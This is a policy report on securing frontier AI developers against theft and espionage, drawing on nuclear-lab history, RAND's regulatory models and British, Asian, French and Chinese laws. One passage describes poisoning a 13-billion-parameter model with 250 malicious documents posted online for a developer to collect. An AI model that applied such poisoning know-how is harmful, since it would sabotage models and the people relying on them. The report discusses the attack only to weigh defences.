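In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended a compromise in which researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could suggest changes, and the researchers could ignore them. This placed little burden on researchers, but it couldn't stop anyone determined to publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request. This pause is also voluntary, though the agency is considering stronger rules.

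Britain's experience suggests that independent discovery can undo secrecy within a few years in a field like this. By 1974, mathematicians at its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which the agency kept secret until 1997. But Hellman and Whitfield Diffie published the basic idea in 1976 without knowing about the British work. Public-key encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping, so suppressing it successfully would have had a large economic cost.

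### How well do the nuclear laboratories keep secrets?

The government owns the three main nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, but contractors run them and employ their scientists. Anyone who handles Restricted Data needs a Q or L clearance from the Energy Department. The department also divides the most sensitive weapons data into compartments, a strict form of need to know.

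An AI developer could work under the same arrangement, keeping its managers and researchers but moving them to a government site under government rules. If an agency paid for the research, it could classify the results without a new statute. The company's earlier models and self-funded work would not be covered unless the company agreed to include them.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, got past the wartime version of this system. He came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team, and American officials relied on Britain's security checks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict compartments, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, largely succeeded in letting scientists inside Los Alamos discuss each other's problems to speed up the work. Fuchs learned enough to give Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested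 a close copy in 1949. An AI project would face the same choice between speeding up research and limiting how many people know the whole design.

Another failure at Los Alamos involved both lax security and a flawed investigation. In 1999 the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of giving China the design of a nuclear warhead. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts for copying weapons files to unsecured computers and portable tapes, but never charged him with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count. The judge apologized to him. The laboratory's former counterintelligence chief said that investigators had focused on Lee largely because of his ethnicity.

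In June 1999 a presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The board called the Energy Department a dysfunctional bureaucracy that couldn't reform itself and proposed giving the weapons work to a more independent agency. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which opened in 2000 and has some autonomy but remains part of the department.

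Problems continued under the new agency, the NNSA. In 2004 Los Alamos halted nearly all its work, parts of it for months, because two classified disks appeared to be missing. It turned out the disks had never existed. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores bomb-grade uranium, and painted slogans on the storage building. The Energy Department's inspector general found that cameras had been broken for months and that guards had grown used to false alarms. One contractor ran the site while another supplied the guards, which made it harder to say who was responsible. In 2014 a panel set up by Congress concluded that the NNSA had not become the effective organization lawmakers wanted.

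Security at the nuclear sites is also expensive. For fiscal year 2026 the NNSA requested roughly $1.2 billion for physical security and about $800 million for information technology and cybersecurity. The largest AI developers could probably afford to protect a few sites on this scale. Judging by the nuclear record, armed guards and isolated networks make theft much harder, but they don't stop a trusted insider and they need constant maintenance.

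### Calls for a national AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the government would get deeply involved by 2027 or 2028 and that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. His main reason was security, since he thought a startup could not stop a determined foreign intelligence service. He thought companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon, and he did not expect literal nationalization.

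In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The proposal covered funding, long-term contracts and priority access to supplies, but not secrecy. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

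The government also compares its Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for AI in science, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the program is much more open than wartime Los Alamos was. Huxiu reports that universities lead 168 of its first 278 projects and that 342 organizations are taking part.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a more extreme version, in which a single project under direct government control develops AGI. Such a project could produce much the same result as nationalization without the government formally taking over the companies. The report warns that a careless or insecure project might damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

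In a more recent proposal from the left, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies for next to nothing because he sees them as a danger to people's lives, jobs and freedom. He also objects to the industry's growing place in the security state, so his plan aims to take power from the companies' owners rather than hide research from China.

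### Would a project provoke rivals?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. They say China would respond if the United States tried to gain a lasting military advantage through AI. It would notice the project because huge data centers are hard to hide, and its response could include spying, cyberattacks on training or even strikes on the data centers. A project meant to protect American AI from sabotage could therefore make sabotage more likely.

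A private company with a similar lead might frighten Beijing almost as much, especially if it supplied the military. The argument is therefore partly about racing for dominance, whether a government or a company does it. Still, a declared government project would remove much of the doubt about how the United States intended to use the technology. Secrecy could add to the fear, because a rival that can't see what a project is doing may assume the worst. The United States could reduce this risk by keeping technical details secret while being open about the project's purpose and safety rules, though a rival would have trouble checking what it was told.

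*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares company, national and US-led allied projects. It finds that a national project may be the most secure, because it can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks, but would also alarm other states and concentrate power. An allied project would give up some security to appear less threatening, and would require several countries' intelligence services to trust each other with the same secrets.

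### Who would watch a secret project?

A government with sole control of the best AI could use it against political opponents or to avoid elections and courts. Leaving the technology with companies doesn't spread power very widely either. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier developers to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because their decisions could also harm millions of people. A national project would move many of those decisions to the White House and give the government the power to prosecute people who talk about them.

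Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House already helps decide which companies get new models. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes lawmakers attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Lawmakers can criticize it partly because companies and journalists can discuss at least some of what is happening. If the models and rules were classified, most members of Congress would depend on a few colleagues with access.

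Secrecy can also hide harm. *Born secret*, a reference article, notes experts' complaints that the nuclear rules hamper reporting on accidents, contamination and public health. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb program injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without meaningful consent. In 1947 an official ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The current classification order forbids classifying information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily check whether officials follow it.

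If frontier AI were made a state secret, one loss would be independent safety research. University researchers and hobbyists regularly find ways around models' safeguards, and a small cleared team would probably miss some of them. Cleared outside inspectors could replace part of this work. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that inspects nuclear weapons sites and publishes many of its findings. The board is a useful model for combining secrecy with oversight, but it was created more than 40 years after the first atomic bombs. An AI project would need a similar body from the start.

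### How atomic secrets differ from AI secrets

| | Atomic bomb in the 1940s | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows | More than 100,000 people worked on the project, but most didn't know its purpose | Thousands of engineers at several competing companies know parts of the methods, and many change employers |
| Commercial use | None for the bomb. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to allow a nuclear power industry | Companies sell access to models to the public and pay for research with the income and investors' money |
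| Independent discovery | The Soviet Union took four years to follow, with help from spies | Rivals often reproduce an advance within months |

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent a year. With 5,000, it is about 39 percent. A government project could reduce the number of people who know, but engineers at other companies would still have the knowledge they had already gained.

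DeepSeek shows how quickly others can catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step, without publishing its training method. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published a method for training it. US agencies now accuse DeepSeek of using distilled American models to train R1, so it may not have been a purely independent discovery. But a secrecy law would have done little to prevent distillation unless it also limited who could use the models.

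The materials also differ. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce but have many ordinary uses. Mark and Scher add that people can develop and share AI research on personal computers, which makes secrecy much harder to enforce.

Even a short-lived secret can be useful. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, though no law required them to. German scientists got their own measurement of graphite wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. An AI developer might benefit similarly from hiding one important result for six months, particularly if the developer were close to automating its own research.

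Narrow secrecy is easier to justify than a nationwide ban on publishing AI research. Model weights are a good candidate because nobody can rediscover a particular set by reading papers, and keeping them secret takes little away from public science. A few methods with a direct military use might also qualify. General training techniques are a poor candidate because several companies are likely to find them at about the same time, and classifying them would restrict American researchers but not Chinese ones.

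## Should AI developers be secured like defense contractors?

Few people want to classify all frontier AI. More want the government to protect AI developers the way it protects defense contractors, but they often mean different things by this. Intelligence agencies give contractors free security help, and contract clauses hold them to binding security standards. Some of their staff do classified work, and the largest contractors earn most of their income from the government. An AI developer could have any of these arrangements without the others, so someone who wants the NSA to brief OpenAI may agree with someone who fears a Pentagon takeover of it.

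Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat developers' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Accepting this still leaves open whether the government should assist developers, give them orders or classify their work.

### From briefings to state secrets

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mostly calls for the government to help AI companies. It warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more than American officials about "internal models", which companies test or use without releasing. Its proposals include classified threat briefings, voluntary guidelines like those the government publishes for biological laboratories, and a lead agency for AI and advanced computing. The proposal closest to compulsion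 is that the government work with industry on security requirements for models kept abroad. IAPS's *After Mythos* likewise proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers on a voluntary basis.

Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wants binding security standards for every AI developer, including those with no military contract. Congress could direct the Pentagon to impose them. This would fix what he sees as two flaws in the 2026 defense act, which covers only military contractors and sets no deadline. He also wants legal protection for employees who report security holes, and exercises in which NSA experts imitate attempts to sabotage a model.

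Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes furthest. For the riskiest models, he proposes government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that makes the models and the methods behind them state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist, has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy. But he objects to a 2025 proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that developers disclose their safety tests and plans, because he doesn't think transparency can stop spies.

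Developers have mostly asked the government for help. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's expertise in cyber and weapons defense and its secure computing environments. It adds that many building blocks of a safety framework already exist, including voluntary commitments and CAISI's testing. OpenAI also praised a joint exercise with CISA on responding to AI security incidents, according to Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight*.

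### Companies that can't, and companies that won't

Arnold and the Cipher Brief article both start from the claim that private companies can't defend against a foreign intelligence service alone. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the latest security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. But the claim mainly supports giving companies government help, whereas binding standards make sense if companies could do more and choose not to.

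The Institute for Progress (IFP 2025) calls the industry's underinvestment in security a "clear market failure". Mahmood adds that security staff have reported pressure not to tell policymakers about serious weaknesses. Those reports date from 2024, and developers have since hired many more counterintelligence staff. The hiring shows that companies will spend something on security, but it doesn't show that they will spend enough to protect the public.

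Arnold compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities, so his proposal also depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. Mitch and colleagues note that in 2023 Meta's then chief AI scientist called fears of an AI catastrophe "preposterously ridiculous". That view is harder to defend now that models can find ways into computer networks, but a model that helps hackers is not necessarily as dangerous as a reactor. The case for clearances and state secrets is therefore weaker than the case for ordinary security improvements.

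Defense contractor security rules might also not be enough to protect AI developers. Foreign states have stolen a great deal from contractors despite these rules, and some attacks on AI don't require a break-in. Mahmood cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker could post such documents on the internet and wait for a developer to collect them as training data, so a company could pass every inspection of its buildings, staff and networks and still train a sabotaged model.

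### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes for the RAND study (one table lists eight), covering chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

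They concluded that a regime needs a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and a means of enforcement. Weakness in any of these caused trouble:

- The program that approves cloud services for federal agencies was so slow that some agencies used uncertified services.
- Some of the scanners that check payment card systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious holes received certificates.
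- The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade.
- Health regulators relied on self-assessment for years. When they began proactive audits, they found that many organizations lacked basic safeguards.

The researchers found no single best way to write the rules. Detailed rules are easy to check but may not suit every site. For example, a fence makes sense around a chemical plant, but not around a campus where one building holds dangerous chemicals. Rules that specify only the result let a company choose its own methods, but the inspector then has to judge whether those methods are good enough.

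One advantage AI has over these industries is its small number of frontier developers. The health regime covers more than a million organizations and at one point had 60 investigators. The same number of inspectors would give each of ten AI developers a team of six.

### RAND's four models

Under enforced standards, Congress would create a new Commerce Department institute out of CAISI and give it power over AI developers. Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to plan for state attackers, undergo regular audits and let government specialists try to break in. They would also have to report significant security incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Fines for the worst failures might start at $10 million plus $5 million a day, with a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. The institute could also halt training.

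The power to halt training would probably matter more than the fines. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach the $400 million cap on fines after 78 days, and might still find paying them cheaper than a $1 billion safeguard. A long halt in training could make it fall behind its competitors.

**Authorization for federal use.** The White House budget office would require developers to secure the systems where they build models before agencies could use those models. The requirements would be stricter for more sensitive government data. Outside assessors would test developers' defenses, and authorization would expire after a set period, such as two years.

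Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to obey the consortium's decisions. No organization of the necessary size exists, though the Frontier Model Forum could grow into one. Third Way's *Check before launch* describes two draft bills with a related idea, under which private "independent verification organizations" would vet models.

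Under **self-regulation with closer state help**, companies would set their own standards, and the government would provide advice, intelligence, staff vetting and simulated attacks. CISA's specialists once spent eight months testing a civilian agency, while private testers typically spend two or three. But CISA lost some of these specialists in 2025. The researchers suggest that developers wary of showing the government their weaknesses start with a "purple team" exercise, in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens.

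The table compares the four models. The judgments about speed are partly inferences from what each model needs before it can start, and the other judgments follow the RAND study.

| Model | Speed | Coverage | Cost to developers | Strength against a capable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | Slow, because Congress must pass a law | All developers of high-risk models | Highest | High |
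| Authorization for federal use | Faster, because it builds on existing purchasing rules | Developers that supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Uncertain, because companies must first create the consortium | Developers that join | Low to medium | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with state help | Fastest, because agencies already offer some of the services | Developers that accept help | Lowest | Low, with gains in particular areas |

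The strength ratings don't entirely match the details. The toughest enforced standards would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4, while federal authorization would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. According to the latest assessments, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could meet that requirement. Agencies would have to waive it or stop using those companies' models for classified work.

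Enforcing security standards would also take more than passing a law, because some of the standards have yet to be written. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's middle security levels with existing technical standards and found that several, including limits on outgoing data, had no formal standard. A regulator could order developers to limit outgoing data, but it would first have to define what counts as an adequate limit.

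Congress was considering a similar regulator in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new body in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a license before release. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had urged the Senate to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. But testing what a model can do is different from testing whether someone can steal it. A check just before release would also come after the period when a rival state has the most to gain from stealing the model.

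### Would research slow down?

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security could slow even rich developers and help competitors in China. This could defeat the purpose of the rules, but only if developers lose more of their lead to the delay than they would have lost to the thefts the rules prevent. In an invented example, an American developer is six months ahead and faces a 30 percent chance of a theft that would erase its lead, so its expected lead is 4.2 months. A safeguard that delays its work by a month cuts the lead to five months if nothing is stolen, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft below 16 percent.

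Nobody knows how much it would cost to secure AI developers like defense contractors, or how much it would slow their work. Arnold wants the government to treat security spending as a joint investment with the companies, which would ease the cost but not the delay. IAPS proposes a small pilot for running models securely, which would measure the cost of doing so but reveal less about securing training, where researchers constantly need to change things.

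### Foreign researchers and small firms

The RAND study also warns that requiring clearances could shut out foreign researchers. Studies of how earlier scrutiny of Chinese ties affected American science suggest this harm is real. But the objection applies mainly to Arnold's plan, because ordinary clearances require citizenship. Mahmood considers unvetted foreign staff a serious threat but doesn't recommend a citizenship rule. The RAND study also suggests background checks without clearances, and these checks could cover noncitizens.

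Small firms also have reason to worry. In studies cited by Mitch and colleagues, many companies with fewer than 50 employees said defense security rules kept them out of government work. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that the companies that have read the White House's secret AI review rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out.

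Compute thresholds can keep much of this burden off small firms, which are unlikely to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But RAND's version of enforced standards would require even developers of models below 10²³ operations to register them and certify that they meet basic rules. Dropping that tier would spare many small developers and probably weaken protection against foreign states only slightly. Small suppliers are a harder case, because an attacker can reach a large developer through a supplier's account. The large developer could limit what its suppliers can access, or pay for their security, instead of leaving them to meet the full standard alone.

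### Outside research and box-ticking

Secrecy could keep out the independent researchers who find dangerous flaws in models. CSET wants more of these researchers to have access, and wants the law to protect them from companies that might suspend their accounts or sue them. It also warns that excessive government secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. Protecting weights need not conflict with any of this, because a researcher can test a model without being able to copy it. Classifying the model and its methods, as Arnold proposes for the highest tier, would harm outside research much more.

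One security expert whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed thought that detailed standards can lead companies to tick boxes and assume that they are safe. Industry certification might reduce this problem, because companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them, but they may also write easier rules. A better remedy is to have skilled attackers test the defenses, because a company can't pass that test just by writing a good policy document.

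### Who would end up in control?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argues that AI's move into national security is not inevitable and that people shouldn't assume it is, as much of this debate does. The worry is that once officials see developers as part of the defense industry, they will expect to control what the companies build and whom they serve.

Defense contractors can come to depend almost entirely on government revenue. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* describes a company that took about 50 years to reach the point where 92.5 percent of its revenue comes from government contracts. Dubach expects AI labs to get there faster, but they are still far from that level. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February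 2026.

But the government can pressure a developer without being its main customer. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it blacklisted the company over limits on military use. Third Way observes that a government veto over new models is "already the status quo". Opposing contractor treatment therefore wouldn't keep the state out of the industry. The more useful question is whether a new security regime would expand or limit this power.

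AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* proposes one such limit, a published ladder that matches each level of risk to a set response. It also calls for clear rules on who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal. A law on security standards could do the same.

Companies can also gain influence over the government. Tucker reported in August that technology companies were proposing ways to keep receiving federal contracts while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI labs and some safety groups have used talk of an arms race to justify looser risk limits than those long applied to nuclear and defense systems. If they are right, calling AI a defense technology could win developers more public money without holding them to the discipline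 that defense engineers normally work under.

### Matching duties to a model's abilities

Several proposals try to limit these costs by reserving the strictest requirements for the most dangerous models. Arnold would impose almost no requirements on low-risk models, require transparency and some secrecy for medium-risk models, and require military-grade security only for the highest-risk models. His thresholds would depend on abilities such as strategic planning and acting without supervision.

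*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that agencies publish a hazard scale within six months, modeled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories, and check that safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. They would have full access to facilities and models, which would make them attractive targets for recruitment by foreign intelligence services. Examiners could do most of this job without copying model weights, so the government should not let them do so.

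The hazard scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A rival state might want a model for other reasons, above all its ability to speed up AI research. The scale would need to cover that ability too, or a developer could leave its most valuable internal model lightly protected.

Timing is also a problem. A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training it, but Arnold himself notes that secure data centers take years to build. RAND's threshold avoids some of this difficulty, because a company can estimate the number of training operations in advance. But that number is only a rough guide to danger, and better methods keep making smaller models more capable.

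CSET's approach would start the slow work of developing the highest levels of security before anyone knows which model will need them. It suggests that several agencies work together to make these levels achievable for companies, with the intelligence agencies and CAISI exploring the options. Defense and intelligence research agencies would fund the difficult engineering, such as a secure way for outsiders to query a model, and could publish the designs for any company to use. Developers could then adopt the strictest protections when a model needed them.

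An effort spread over several agencies still needs someone in charge. People in the RAND interviews already found the number of government contacts confusing. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency, as does the Cipher Brief article. CAISI works most closely with developers, but its future is uncertain. The NSA knows far more about foreign spies, but it is part of the Defense Department, which blacklisted Anthropic.

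## How do the United Kingdom, other allies and China protect their developers?

Britain has no lead agency for AI developers' security either, but its division of labor is simpler than Washington's. MI5, the domestic security service, investigates foreign spies. Its National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises organizations on personnel and physical security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises them on cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute, in the technology department, tests models. None of the four can order a developer to protect its model weights better.

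China relies much more on orders. In 2026 it made Meta give up a $2 billion AI company and gave officials the power to stop people who break technology export rules from leaving the country. Taiwan, South Korea and France fall in between.

### What the British agencies offer

In October 2023 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The NPSA's "Think Before You Link" campaign teaches employees to check whether a recruiter on a networking site is real. The campaign gives much the same advice as an FBI briefing, but a company can use it without waiting for an agent to visit.

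In March 2023, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) replaced a body that had concentrated on critical infrastructure. It also serves startups and universities, so an AI developer can use its advice without a government contract. The NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre publish *Secure Innovation*, which advises young technology companies to make a board member responsible for security, identify their most important assets, and check investors and suppliers before signing agreements. The guidance is too basic to teach much to a frontier developer that employs former intelligence officers, but it might help the developer's small suppliers a lot.

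The NCSC helps organizations recover from serious attacks and runs a free service that alerts them when it detects signs of an intruder on their networks. In September 2024 the government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, which gives their operators more support in an emergency. Ministers introduced a bill in November 2025 to impose binding cybersecurity duties on large data centers.

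The AI Security Institute gets early access to models under voluntary agreements. It mostly studies what the models can do and whether users can get around their safeguards, not whether a spy could copy the weights. Like the American testers, it is also a possible target because of its access.

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. A developer should assess threats such as poisoned training data, keep track of its models and data, control who can access them, check its suppliers, test before release, and delete old models securely. The code recommends proportionate protection of confidential model weights but doesn't specify which attackers that protection should stop, so a company could follow it and still be at SL2. The EU's code of practice does require signatories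 to name the attackers they plan for. ETSI, a European standards body, has turned the British code into a technical specification, so customers can write it into contracts.

### A spying law that fits model weights

The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to copy or disclose a trade secret without permission on behalf of a foreign power or to benefit one, with a prison sentence of up to 14 years. The voluntary code has no real equivalent. The secret must be valuable because few people know it, and its owner must reasonably be expected to protect it, but it doesn't have to be classified or belong to the government. Model weights and unpublished training methods easily qualify.

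The Act also makes it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service in Britain, so police can step in before a recruited engineer has copied anything. Sabotage for a foreign power carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

The National Security Act 2023 also fixed a weakness in the old law. The Official Secrets Act 1911 covered information useful to an "enemy". In September 2025 prosecutors dropped a case under that act against two men accused of spying for China, because they couldn't get evidence that the government had regarded China as a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. The 2023 Act refers to any "foreign power", so that problem shouldn't come up again. But the first convictions under it were for a Russian-linked arson attack on a London warehouse, and they are little evidence of how well the Act would work against someone who steals a training method.

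### Screening the buyers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a purchase or attach conditions to it. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI, according to the UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)*. A purchase made without the required approval is legally void.

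The AI category covers only companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people and objects, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company whose frontier model finds software flaws would presumably qualify. Ministers can also examine deals outside the mandatory categories, including purchases of intellectual property. The first deal they blocked, in 2022, would have licensed the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

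In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, of which 1,135 were mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The law firm Bristows reports that officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 for a full assessment, along with six that nobody had notified. Final orders, the government's formal remedies, fell from 17 to nine, and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests that ministers may be getting more selective. One order blocked a deal, and the other eight allowed deals on conditions, which the law firm Katten says can include information security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property.

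These totals cover all 17 areas, so they don't measure how often the law has protected an AI company. Defense accounted for 58 percent of notifications. The government plans to narrow the mandatory rules for AI and widen them for data centers, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). That would be a reasonable trade-off if the AI deals no longer covered are mostly purchases of firms that only use AI tools.

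### Google DeepMind, between two governments

DeepMind, Britain's most important AI developer, has belonged to the American company Google since 2014. Ministers can't review the purchase under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which applies only to deals completed from November 2020.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits a DeepMind engineer in London to copy model weights. MI5 would investigate and British police would make the arrest. But if the weights were on Google's servers in the United States, and Google's headquarters in California held the records of who opened them, the FBI would also investigate. The British trade secrets offense would apply if the engineer copied the weights in London. If the theft took place entirely abroad, the offense would apply only if a British person or company held the secret, which could depend on which part of Google legally controls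 the weights.

Responsibility for prevention is split as well. The NPSA can brief DeepMind's London staff, but Google's executives set the security budget. California imposes the firmest legal duty to publish a plan for protecting the weights, and Britain has no such law. The American and British governments both test the models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind agreed in May to give CAISI access to unreleased models, and Britain's AI Security Institute has its own arrangement with the company.

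The British and US governments have unusual trust in each other's intelligence agencies, so this overlap may do little harm in a spy case. A dispute over access would be harder to resolve. A US order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026 could lock British researchers in London out of a model they had helped to build, and British law gives ministers no obvious way to block such an order.

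### Taiwan, South Korea and France

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish the theft of "national core key technologies" more severely. Anyone who steals one for a hostile foreign power faces 5 to 12 years in prison. The government's first list, published in December 2023, has 22 technologies, including processes for making chips at 14 nanometers or smaller. People whose work on listed technologies receives enough public funding also need permission to visit mainland China, and the requirement can last for up to three years after they leave the job.

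In August 2025 prosecutors used the law against three engineers accused of taking the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced process technology to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier. TSMC had noticed unusual file access itself and reported it, as Google and OpenAI did with their own insiders.

South Korea keeps a similar list of "national core technologies", mostly in manufacturing industries such as chips, displays, batteries and ships. A company needs government approval to export a listed technology that it developed with public research money, and must report the export if it used its own money. Leaking a listed technology abroad carries a minimum of three years in prison. Under a 2022 law, a company with designated strategic technology can also sign agreements with key specialists that restrict moves to foreign competitors. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for information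 about these specialists' trips abroad, but the government doesn't stop them from travelling.

Lists like these suit chipmaking, where a process takes years to develop and officials can describe it in a sentence. They would suit AI research less well. Its methods change within months, so a list might mostly name things competitors already know, though model weights would be easier to list.

France has a form of vetting that American developers lack. A laboratory or company doing sensitive work can have part of its premises designated a *zone à régime restrictif*, or restricted zone. Anyone who wants to work there, French or foreign, needs approval after a government security check, but doesn't need a security clearance or access to government secrets. Entering without permission is a crime. This system is close to the lighter status that a US program could adopt for AI researchers, and it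 admits noncitizens. Its main drawback is delay. French computer scientists have complained that foreign recruits may take other jobs while they wait for approval.

Mistral, the leading French AI developer, would be an obvious candidate for such a zone. So far the state's visible support for it has been commercial. The public investment bank has invested in it, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models on French-controlled computers. Mistral's largest outside investor is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11 percent. European investment makes Mistral less dependent on investors further away but doesn't secure its model weights.

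### The Five Eyes statement is about everyone else

On June 22, 2026, the cyber agency heads of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

The Five Eyes agencies were writing to business leaders about attacks that use AI. They asked for faster patching, stronger access controls and readiness for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organizations across Canada. AI developers should take all of these measures, as should other organizations. The summaries and the statement's main message contain no program for protecting the companies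 that build the models.

In October 2023, the security chiefs of the Five Eyes countries met technology executives in California and issued shared principles based on Britain's *Secure Innovation* advice. In April 2024, the countries' cyber agencies published guidance on deploying AI systems, which included storing model weights in specially protected hardware. By contrast, the NSA lists only American agencies behind the September 2026 advisory on distillation. The allies may have had little evidence of their own to add, since the advisory concerned American models.

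### China's published rules

Several Chinese laws can apply to a private AI developer, whether or not the government owns its work.

**Technology exports.** China's technology import and export regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or cooperation, and expressly include trade secrets. Its Export Control Law covers technical data and applies when a Chinese citizen or company supplies a controlled item to a foreigner, much like an American deemed export. Officials also keep a catalog of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Beijing added recommendation algorithms to it in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* translates the December 2023 version.

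China's state secrets law requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and it restricts them for a time after they leave those jobs. It covers an engineer at a private company only if the work involves such secrets, but it defines them by their bearing on national security and interests, regardless of who funded the research.

China's revised counter-espionage law of July 2023 extends beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. Designated organizations must train their staff to guard against spies and manage people in sensitive posts. The state security ministry can stop citizens from leaving the country if it thinks they might endanger national security abroad, even if they have done nothing wrong.

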